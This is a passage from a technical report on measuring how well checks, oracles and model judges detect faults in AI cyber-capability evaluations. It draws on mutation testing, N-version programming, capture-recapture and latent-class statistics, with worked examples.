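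Bundt and colleagues add that people had already tested some of these programs heavily and removed the easy bugs. Likewise, if an evaluator has run the same checks on a cyber environment every week for a year and repaired every reported fault, the remaining native faults are mostly ones the checks can't detect. The checks will then detect a smaller share of the native faults than of the planted ones, even if the planted faults are perfect copies of those the environment had at the start.

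### The coupling hypothesis

Planted faults could still be useful for improving checks if mutation testing is right to assume a coupling effect between simple and complex faults. To test this hypothesis, researchers look for links between individual planted faults and real ones. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) treats a planted fault as coupled to a real one if every test that catches the planted fault also catches the real one. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) adds a weaker, "probabilistic" kind of coupling, in which only some of the tests that catch the planted fault also catch the real one.

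Suppose an evaluator plants a fault by deleting the flag file from the file server. The check that looks for the file and the check that runs the reference solution both fail. If a native fault removes the whole folder, both checks fail again, and the coupling is perfect. If the file is there but the web server has no permission to read it, only the reference solution fails, and the coupling is probabilistic. If the prompt names the wrong server, both checks pass, and the faults are not coupled.

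Some of the strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from Google. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed nearly 15 million mutants, the altered copies of code that mutation testing creates. It also examined the code changes that had introduced real, high-priority faults, and found that mutation testing would have reported a mutant that the existing tests missed but that the tests later written for the repair catch. Writing a test for that mutant might have prevented the fault.

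A classification of 357 real faults by Just and colleagues, which *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reuses, gives more mixed support:

| Relation to planted faults | Real faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 262 | 73% |
| Would need stronger or new kinds of planted change | 32 | 9% |
| Not coupled | 63 | 18% |

The evidence against the hypothesis is strongest where researchers plant few faults. *IBIR* (2020) compared ordinary mutation with a method that plants faults based on bug reports. With 100 planted faults for each real one, ordinary mutation produced at least one coupled fault for fewer than 1% of the real faults. This may not contradict the 73%, because a tool that plants more faults has a better chance of producing a coupled one. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* points this out and corrects for it by comparing equal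 numbers of faults. The 73% is therefore not a reliable guide for an evaluator who can plant only 20 defects.

These studies include only faults that somebody eventually found. They therefore omit faults that no test has detected, which are the ones the estimate of undiscovered faults is meant to count.

Strong coupling between planted and native faults means that a check added to catch a missed planted fault will probably catch some native ones too. It does not show that checks catch both kinds at the same rate. Strong coupling is therefore a good reason to use planted faults to improve the checks, but a much weaker reason to use them to estimate how many faults remain.

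### Masking by native faults

Native faults can also distort the detection rate for planted faults. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted 20 faults in the software of a simulated car to compare two ways of generating test situations. The software already had so many native faults that about a third of the runs had an accident even when no fault was planted. These accidents would have masked the effects of planted faults that were harder to trigger, so Hawkins and Alexander used only the seven that were easiest to trigger.

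Native faults could also inflate the detection rate for planted ones. If a planted fault did no harm but a native one caused an accident in the same run, the system recorded the planted fault as found. Suppose native faults cause an accident in a third of runs, independently of the planted fault. A planted fault that causes an accident in 40% of runs will then appear to cause one in 60%, and a planted fault that never causes an accident will appear to cause one in 33%.

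Both methods found all seven faults. Hawkins and Alexander suspect that harder faults might have revealed a difference between the methods, but using such faults would have required more mature software with fewer native faults.

Faults already present in a cyber environment can be mistaken for a planted defect or prevent the checks from reaching it. If an existing fault sometimes cuts the connection to the file server, the reference solution will sometimes fail, and an evaluator who counts any failure as a detection will credit the checks with finding a planted defect they never reached. If the web server is dead, the reference solution stops there and never tests a planted error in the expected flag. A single run on a copy without the planted defect can miss an intermittent fault, so the evaluator should run the copies with and without the defect equally often and compare how often each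 raises an alarm.

### Ways to make planted faults more representative

An evaluator can recreate faults that have occurred before. This helped in *IBIR*, where faults based on bug reports included one coupled to the real fault in 36% of cases, compared with under 1% for ordinary mutation. Klees and colleagues also lean towards using real programs with known bugs. Cyber evaluators have suitable cases to copy, such as the prompt that named "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", or the Cybench target whose network address did not resolve. But developers may already have adjusted their checks to catch well-known failures, and past failures can't represent a kind of fault nobody has noticed.

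Concealing the planted faults makes it harder to tune checks to them. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) describes a plan to give developers new sets of unknown bugs and grade their results automatically. Klees and colleagues also suggest changing part of a test set regularly. Rode0day did this, but using a dictionary was still enough to find most of its bugs because many had the same kind of trigger. Evaluators therefore need to conceal the types of fault as well as their locations, perhaps by asking a second team to choose them.

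Comparing planted and native detection rates tests the assumption directly, but it requires native faults that someone found without using the checks. Suppose reviewers read the records of failed runs and find ten faults, of which the checks had caught four. The native rate is then 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 69%. If the 8 native faults that the checks found are typical, the total could be from about 12 to 48. That range is too wide to give a useful count, but it is a reason not to report 2 undiscovered faults. The reviewers may also miss the same faults as the checks, which would make the native rate look too high.

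Calculating detection rates separately for each class can correct for a planted set with the wrong mix of faults. In the earlier example, the checks caught every planted defect in the target, tools and network but only one of the four in the instructions. Suppose four of the 8 native faults found are in the instructions and the other four are elsewhere. The pooled detection rate of 80% still gives an estimated total of 10 native faults. Estimating by class gives 4/0.25 = 16 faults in the instructions and 4 elsewhere, for a total of 20. The checks would then have caught only 40% of the native faults, even though the planted faults represent each class perfectly. This correction doesn't help if the planted faults within a class are unrepresentative, and the 25% rate is based on only four planted defects.

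### CatchBench's five admission tests

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for tools that look for faults in AI agents' configurations and run records. It lists five tests that planted faults must pass before they count as evidence. The right-hand column applies these tests to a cyber environment.

| CatchBench's test | Possible application to a cyber environment |
|---|---|
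| The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure | An incident report describes a similar broken tool or wrong address |
| No simple method can detect the fault from traces of how it was planted | A search for recently changed files doesn't reveal it |
| Altered and clean runs remain statistically comparable | Broken copies don't stand out by their size, start-up time or log length |
| The labels don't depend on the detector | A record made during planting, not the checks, determines where the fault is |
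| People confirm that it is a real fault in a sound environment | An expert confirms that the defect would stop a capable agent and that nothing else would |

Zhao and colleagues applied the tests to two sets of faults they had planted. In the first set, they altered the recorded links between an agent's steps. This broke a pattern that every clean record followed, so a simple rule could detect the faults perfectly and the set failed the second test. In the other set, they changed a value in the record and rebuilt the links from it, which kept the pattern intact. This set's results on the first three tests were still undetermined. Both sets passed the fourth test, and neither had yet met the fifth. Zhao and colleagues therefore give neither set any weight as evidence in their results.

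LAVA-M would probably fail the second test, because a dictionary of constants finds its bugs by exploiting how LAVA planted them. The five tests are good at filtering out planted faults like these. But none of them compares how often checks catch planted faults with how often they catch native ones, so a set of planted faults could pass all five and still give the wrong estimate of undiscovered faults.

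### Faults that simple planting misses in cyber environments

Deleting a file or blocking a connection produces a fault that is present in every run and usually involves one component. Hawkins and Alexander note that random testing rarely finds faults that depend on several conditions or a particular sequence of events. Cyber environments can also have faults of this kind.

Timing problems may appear in only some runs. If a web server starts too late in one run out of 20, a check that starts the environment once has a 5% chance of detecting the problem, and ten fresh starts raise this to 40%. Either check would detect a planted dead server every time. To plant a more realistic fault, the evaluator can delay the server's start by a random time, then measure how often the checks detect the delay and how often it makes the reference solution fail.

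Interactions between machines can break a cyber range even if each machine works alone. Suppose the agent has to steal a database password from an office computer, but someone has changed the password on the database server without updating the copy on the office computer. Both machines would pass separate checks. A reference solution that reads the password from the office computer would fail and expose the fault, while one with the new password written into it would succeed and miss the fault. A range with 20 machines has 190 pairs, so an evaluator can't plant a mismatch in every one. The pairs on the intended attack route are a sensible place to start, although an agent may take a different route.

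Valid attacks that nobody anticipated are the hardest to represent. An evaluator can alter the reference solution to see whether the oracle accepts another method, but only if someone has thought of that method. Agents often find methods of their own, as GPT-5.5 did in ExploitGym, so an oracle could accept every planted alternative and still reject many of the attacks that agents use.

The evaluator can get better evidence by having skilled people or several different models attack the target without knowing what the oracle checks. A reviewer then looks through the recorded failures for attacks that worked. Each wrongly rejected attack is a native fault, which the evaluator can add to the planted set for later versions. The resulting error rate covers only the methods these attackers tried, so a new model with a different approach is a reason to repeat the review.

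## Imperfect oracles and checks that fail together

A reviewer who searches runs recorded as failures for attacks that worked can also be wrong. Evaluators can measure an oracle's accuracy only by comparing its verdicts with another judgement of what happened, such as the reviewer's, which is called the reference judgement. If both are wrong about the same runs, the oracle looks more accurate than it is.

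### Measuring an oracle against an imperfect reference

Suppose agents take over the web server in 40 runs. In 30, they create an administrator account, which the oracle checks for. In the other 10, they plant a program that accepts remote commands, and the oracle records a failure. The oracle's own sensitivity (g in the earlier formula) is therefore 75%. The evaluator measures it by asking an expert to read the runs and decide which attacks worked.

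| The expert's mistakes | Runs the expert counts as successes | Of those, recorded by the oracle | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Misses the same 10 as the oracle | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Misses 10 independently of the oracle | 30 | 22.5 on average | 75% on average |
| Misses 10 that the oracle records | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Misses none, but counts 10 failures that the oracle rejects | 50 | 30 | 60% |

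An expert who also thinks of a takeover as a new account will miss the same 10 runs as the oracle, so those runs drop out of the calculation. More runs then make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 30 matches out of 30, the 95% lower limit on the oracle's sensitivity is about 90%, and with 300 out of 300 it is 99%, although the true value is still 75%.

The measurement is right on average if the expert's oversights are independent of the oracle's and the expert never counts a failed attack as a success. The first condition makes the 30 successes the expert recognises a representative sample of the 40. If the second fails, some of the oracle's correct verdicts are counted as errors, as in the last row.

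### Why miss rates don't always multiply

Evaluators often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. If each check misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have correlation ρ and each check misses a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Both checks then miss the same 12% of faults, three times the 4% expected from multiplying their miss rates. The last column below applies this to broken tasks, again assuming that 90% of tasks are solvable before the checks and that every solvable task passes.

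| Correlation of misses | Faults that both checks miss | Chance that a task that passed both is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 97.8% |

The regulator in Kaur's example required at least 99%. Two checks would comfortably meet that requirement if they were independent, but would fall short if their correlation were above about 0.32.

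People may call two checks independent for several reasons, most of which don't justify multiplying:

| What is separate | What the checks may still share |
|---|---|
| Authors | A specification, a textbook or an idea of how the attack works |
| Information | The same hard cases, which defeat people who have never seen each other's work |
| Code | A log file or machine image that both programs read |
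| Model families | Similar training data, and similar gaps in it |

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives the rate at which both miss only if their errors are independent. Errors are independent when one check missing a fault doesn't change the probability that the other misses it. Using separate authors or models for the checks may make independence more likely, but the only way to find out is to run both checks on the same cases and count the faults that both miss.

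### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers have tried to make errors independent by having programmers work separately. In N-version programming, several programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote among them decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a large test of whether such versions fail independently.

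Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18 more. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one so that the entry test wouldn't filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases.

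A 28th program, the "gold" program, supplied the reference answers. Each case had 241 outputs, and any difference from the gold program counted as a failure. The gold program had run on several million cases in an earlier experiment, and reviewers had read its code, but it could still have shared a fault with all 27 others. Knight and Leveson point out that such a fault would have hidden further joint failures, so finding it would only have strengthened their conclusion.

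Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight versions failed. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 cases where version 8, from Virginia, failed. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

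More than one programmer made the same mistake in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle the points form can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers checked for only one of the two. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson don't attribute either mistake to the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more versions.

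### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so it gives only their side.

One objection was that the students had worked too casually and that 200 test cases were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

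The critics also cited a UCLA experiment in which 82 faults were removed from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, which can happen even if their faults are different. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent.

Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a group of versions as failing whenever a majority failed, even if the wrong answers differed. They replied that a system that produces no usable answer has also failed. The objection matters less for oracles with yes-or-no verdicts, because two oracles that misjudge the same run must give the same wrong verdict, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake.

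A NASA-led group tested 20 other programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included Kelly, came to the same conclusion.

Redundancy still helped. In the original experiment, the average version failed on 0.07% of cases, while the average group of three lacked a correct majority on about 0.004%, an improvement of 15 to 20 times. If the versions had failed independently, the group rate would have been about 0.0001%. These were small programs for one task, so the figures don't carry over to checks on cyber environments. But the experiment shows that people working 3,000 miles apart can make closely related errors, and that a second check can be well worth having even when multiplying failure rates greatly overstates its value.

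### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

Two reviewers can also provide an estimate of the faults that neither has found. Suppose one finds 12 faults in an environment and the other, working alone, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, and so has probably found about half of all the faults. If 10 is half, the total is 20:

N ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

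Together they have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. This method, called capture-recapture, resembles Mills's estimator but uses one reviewer's finds in place of the planted faults. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* calculates the remainder directly. It multiplies the number found only by one source by the number found only by the other, then divides by the number found by both, which here gives 6 × 4 / 6 = 4. With numbers this small, one more fault in common would lower the estimated total from 20 to about 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24.

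The estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of faults. Suppose the environment has 15 more faults in its instructions, and neither reviewer reads the instructions. One reviewer still finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 35.

This can happen even if the reviewers don't share training or talk to each other. Suppose an environment has 10 easy faults, each of which either reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, each of which either finds 10% of the time, and that the reviewers find any given fault independently. Each finds 12 faults on average, with about 8.4 in common, so the estimated total is about 17. Together they have found about 16 different faults, so only one or two appear to remain when there are actually about 24.

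The estimate can also be too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that this happens when a case in one source is less likely to appear in the other. Two reviewers would produce this error if one concentrated on the instructions and the other on the scoring program, because they would find few faults in common.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several versions of the method on real software data and found that they tended to underestimate the number of faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version is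 accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An evaluator with two reviewers should therefore treat an estimate of 20 as a probable minimum.

With a third reviewer, an evaluator can look for dependence between the first two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. In the Philippine study, two official sources depended heavily on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records. An evaluator could similarly merge the findings of two reviewers from the same team and compare them with an outsider's.

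### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that the error rates of two imperfect tests can be estimated from their results alone, provided that the same people take both tests and come from two populations with different rates of the disease. In a cyber evaluation, the tests could be a state check and a model that reads the run records, and the populations could be runs by a weak agent and runs by a strong one.

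The method has six unknowns, which are a sensitivity and a specificity for each test and the true success rate in each population. Each run gives one of four results: both tests record a success, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four proportions add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers and the two populations supply six. If the first test has sensitivity Se₁ and specificity Sp₁, the second has Se₂ and Sp₂, and the true success rate is π, then

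P(both record a success) = π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

The other proportions have similar formulas, and a computer can find the values that best fit the data.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than the other. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations, which could fail if a strong agent uses unusual attacks that the state check misses. The multiplication in the formula depends on the third assumption, that the tests are conditionally independent. This means that among real successes, and separately among real failures, knowing one test's result doesn't help predict the other's.

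The method fails when both tests miss the same successes. Suppose the weak agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and the strong agent in 80 of 100, and both tests miss the same quarter of these successes but accept no failures. The tests then agree on every run and record 30 and 60 successes. The best-fitting values are a sensitivity of 100% for both tests and success rates of 30% and 60%. These values fit the data perfectly, but the true sensitivity is 75% and the true success rates are 40% and 80%.

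With three tests, one population is enough. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show that with only three, the data cannot reveal whether conditional independence holds. They applied the method to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition was known, and then compared its estimates with the actual values:

| Test | Sensitivity, estimated | Sensitivity, actual | Specificity, estimated | Specificity, actual |
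|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

The tests tended to make the same errors, and the method treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The estimates also suggested classifying people by the majority of the three tests. This rule missed 30% of those with impaired hearing and wrongly flagged 42% of those without it. A majority vote among three related judges could fail the same way.

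Statisticians can add terms for dependence if they know which tests work alike. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two blood tests that measure the same biological process. Two oracles that read the same log file would be similar. But the terms add unknowns, and Pepe and Janes note that even with four or more tests, the data are usually still not enough to distinguish one form of dependence from another. They advise strongly against using the method with only three tests. An evaluator who can get reliable verdicts on even a modest sample of runs is better off measuring the oracle against those verdicts.

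### One author for the task, solution and oracle

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one misunderstanding defeats several checks. Cyber evaluations are prone to this because the same person often writes the task, the reference solution and the oracle.

In the web-server example, an author who thinks of a takeover as creating an administrator account will write a solution that creates one and an oracle that looks for one. The solution will pass, but this shows only that the author was consistent, not that the solution or the oracle is correct. If the same author then plants faults to measure the checks, they will probably not think to plant a takeover that creates no new account.

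The reference solution is therefore much better at revealing faults in the installation than errors in the author's idea of the attack, and a single miss rate for the check hides this difference. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about testing in general, that people who write test data are likely to make the same errors that programmers commonly make.

Having a second author write the oracle helps only if that person doesn't inherit the first author's assumptions. A second author who starts by reading the reference solution will probably look for the same evidence as the first, such as a new account. They may choose different evidence if they are given only the claim that the evaluation should support, such as "the agent can run commands on the server as administrator".

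### Judges related to the tested model

A model that judges runs may share weaknesses with the model under test. Suppose an agent opens a working command shell, misreads the output and reports that the attack failed. A judge from the same model family may misread the output too and agree that the attack failed.

A judge from another developer may not do better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of model judge, and the correlation persisted with each vendor's more advanced models.

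Song tested how much a second model adds to a review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session without the original conversation, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

Both models missed 65 of the 150 errors, so at least one model caught the other 85. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been about 96. The second model helped less than independence would predict because the misses were correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.31 calculated from the published counts.

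The gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song's results also depend on a matching program that nobody checked by hand, and the headline comparison uses one of the more successful combinations of runs. The experiment involved no cyber attacks.

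Changing models can introduce new errors. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other developers' models to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and 136 of these were claims that a feature or tool didn't exist. A judge unfamiliar with a new attack technique could reject a successful run for the same reason. Asking the same model again doesn't look promising either. A second review in the same session was the only set-up that scored significantly worse than a single review by the same model in a new session.

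### A pre-registered comparison of critics

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) compared critics from the same provider as the test writer with critics from a different provider. Otterson pre-registered the hypotheses, programs and analysis. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for a Python program, and a mutation-testing tool listed the small changes to the program that these tests missed. A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then wrote further tests to catch those changes. The tool, rather than a model, determined whether each change was caught.

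The first experiment produced usable comparisons on four programs. The final tests from the two set-ups differed on only five changes, all in one program and all in favour of the critic from OpenAI. This result missed the planned threshold for significance (p = 0.0625). On the other three programs, both set-ups caught at least 98.6% of the changes, so there was almost no room for a difference.

An earlier analysis wrongly found 217 catches that only OpenAI's critic made and none that only Claude made (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). This result came from a 16,000-token output limit that applied only to Claude. The limit cut off Claude's longer replies, and the software rejected them and recorded no catches. The verdicts were mechanical, but the software around them produced false negatives for only one model. A review of the finished analysis exposed the error after every counted run was complete.

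A further review, by other models, showed that each critic had started from different initial tests. Otterson therefore gave both critics the same starting tests in the second experiment, with five repetitions on each of four programs. Claude caught an average of 78% of the remaining changes, and OpenAI's critic caught 17.8 percentage points more (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). One repetition, in which Claude's replies failed because of a formatting error and a raised output limit, accounted for 39 of the 66 extra catches. Without that repetition, the gap is 12.9 points.

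OpenAI's critic also cost less to run, at $2.01 compared with $11.14 for Claude, mainly because it wrote far less text. This is a reason to try more than one critic, but not evidence that a different provider is better in general. Otterson stresses that the study compares two particular models, each with its own interface and limits. The study also measures how many more faults a critic catches, not whether two critics' errors are independent.

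### Remedies and their cost

| Remedy | Shared cause that it can remove | What may remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second oracle that uses different evidence | Reliance on one by-product of the attack | An attack that leaves neither by-product | Programming and testing |
| A judge from another provider | Some gaps specific to one model family | Errors that most models make | Model use and extra false alarms |
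| A solver who sees only the agent's instructions | The author's unstated assumptions | Steps that are hard for everyone | Hours or days of skilled work per task |
| An expert who checks a sample of runs | Errors common to the automated checks | Errors that the expert shares | Skilled work for each run |

Choosing different evidence is probably the best place to start. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently. For the web server, an evaluator could keep the check for a new account and add a protected file that only an administrator can change. An agent that takes over the server without creating an account could then prove it by writing a random value to the file. Shape of Code notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write several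 versions of a program. But if one model writes both oracles from the same description, it may put the same misunderstanding into each.

The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the oracles' verdicts. Suppose two oracles each miss 20% of real successes. If a verdict of success from either one is enough, the pair misses 4% when their errors are independent and 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both must report success, the pair misses 36% and 28%, respectively. Accepting either verdict reduces false negatives but lets through more false positives, so the evaluator should accept either one provisionally and then review the runs on which the oracles disagree.

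Planted faults make it easy to measure whether two checks tend to fail together. The evaluator can run both checks on the same 20 planted faults and count the ones both miss. If each check misses four, independent checks would have 0.8 joint misses on average. Three or more would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time, so three would be good evidence that the checks share a weakness. The evaluator should then use the observed joint miss rate of 15% (95% Wilson interval, 5% to 36%) instead of the 4% obtained by multiplying the individual miss rates. The result applies to native faults only if the planted ones are representative of them.

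Reviewing only the runs on which the two checks disagree can't uncover errors that both make. An expert also needs to examine some runs that both recorded as failures, as Ding and Wu's reviewers did with labels on which both rounds had agreed. If the expert finds no real success in 59 randomly chosen runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of missed successes among such runs is 5%. At half an hour per run, this takes about 30 hours. The limit assumes that the expert recognises every success, so the expert should have evidence that the checks didn't use, such as a saved copy of the target to test whether the agent's access still works.

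An independent solver gives the best protection against the task author's assumptions, but using one on every task takes too much work, especially on long ranges such as The Last Ones. Evaluators can reserve independent solving for the tasks that matter most to a safety claim.
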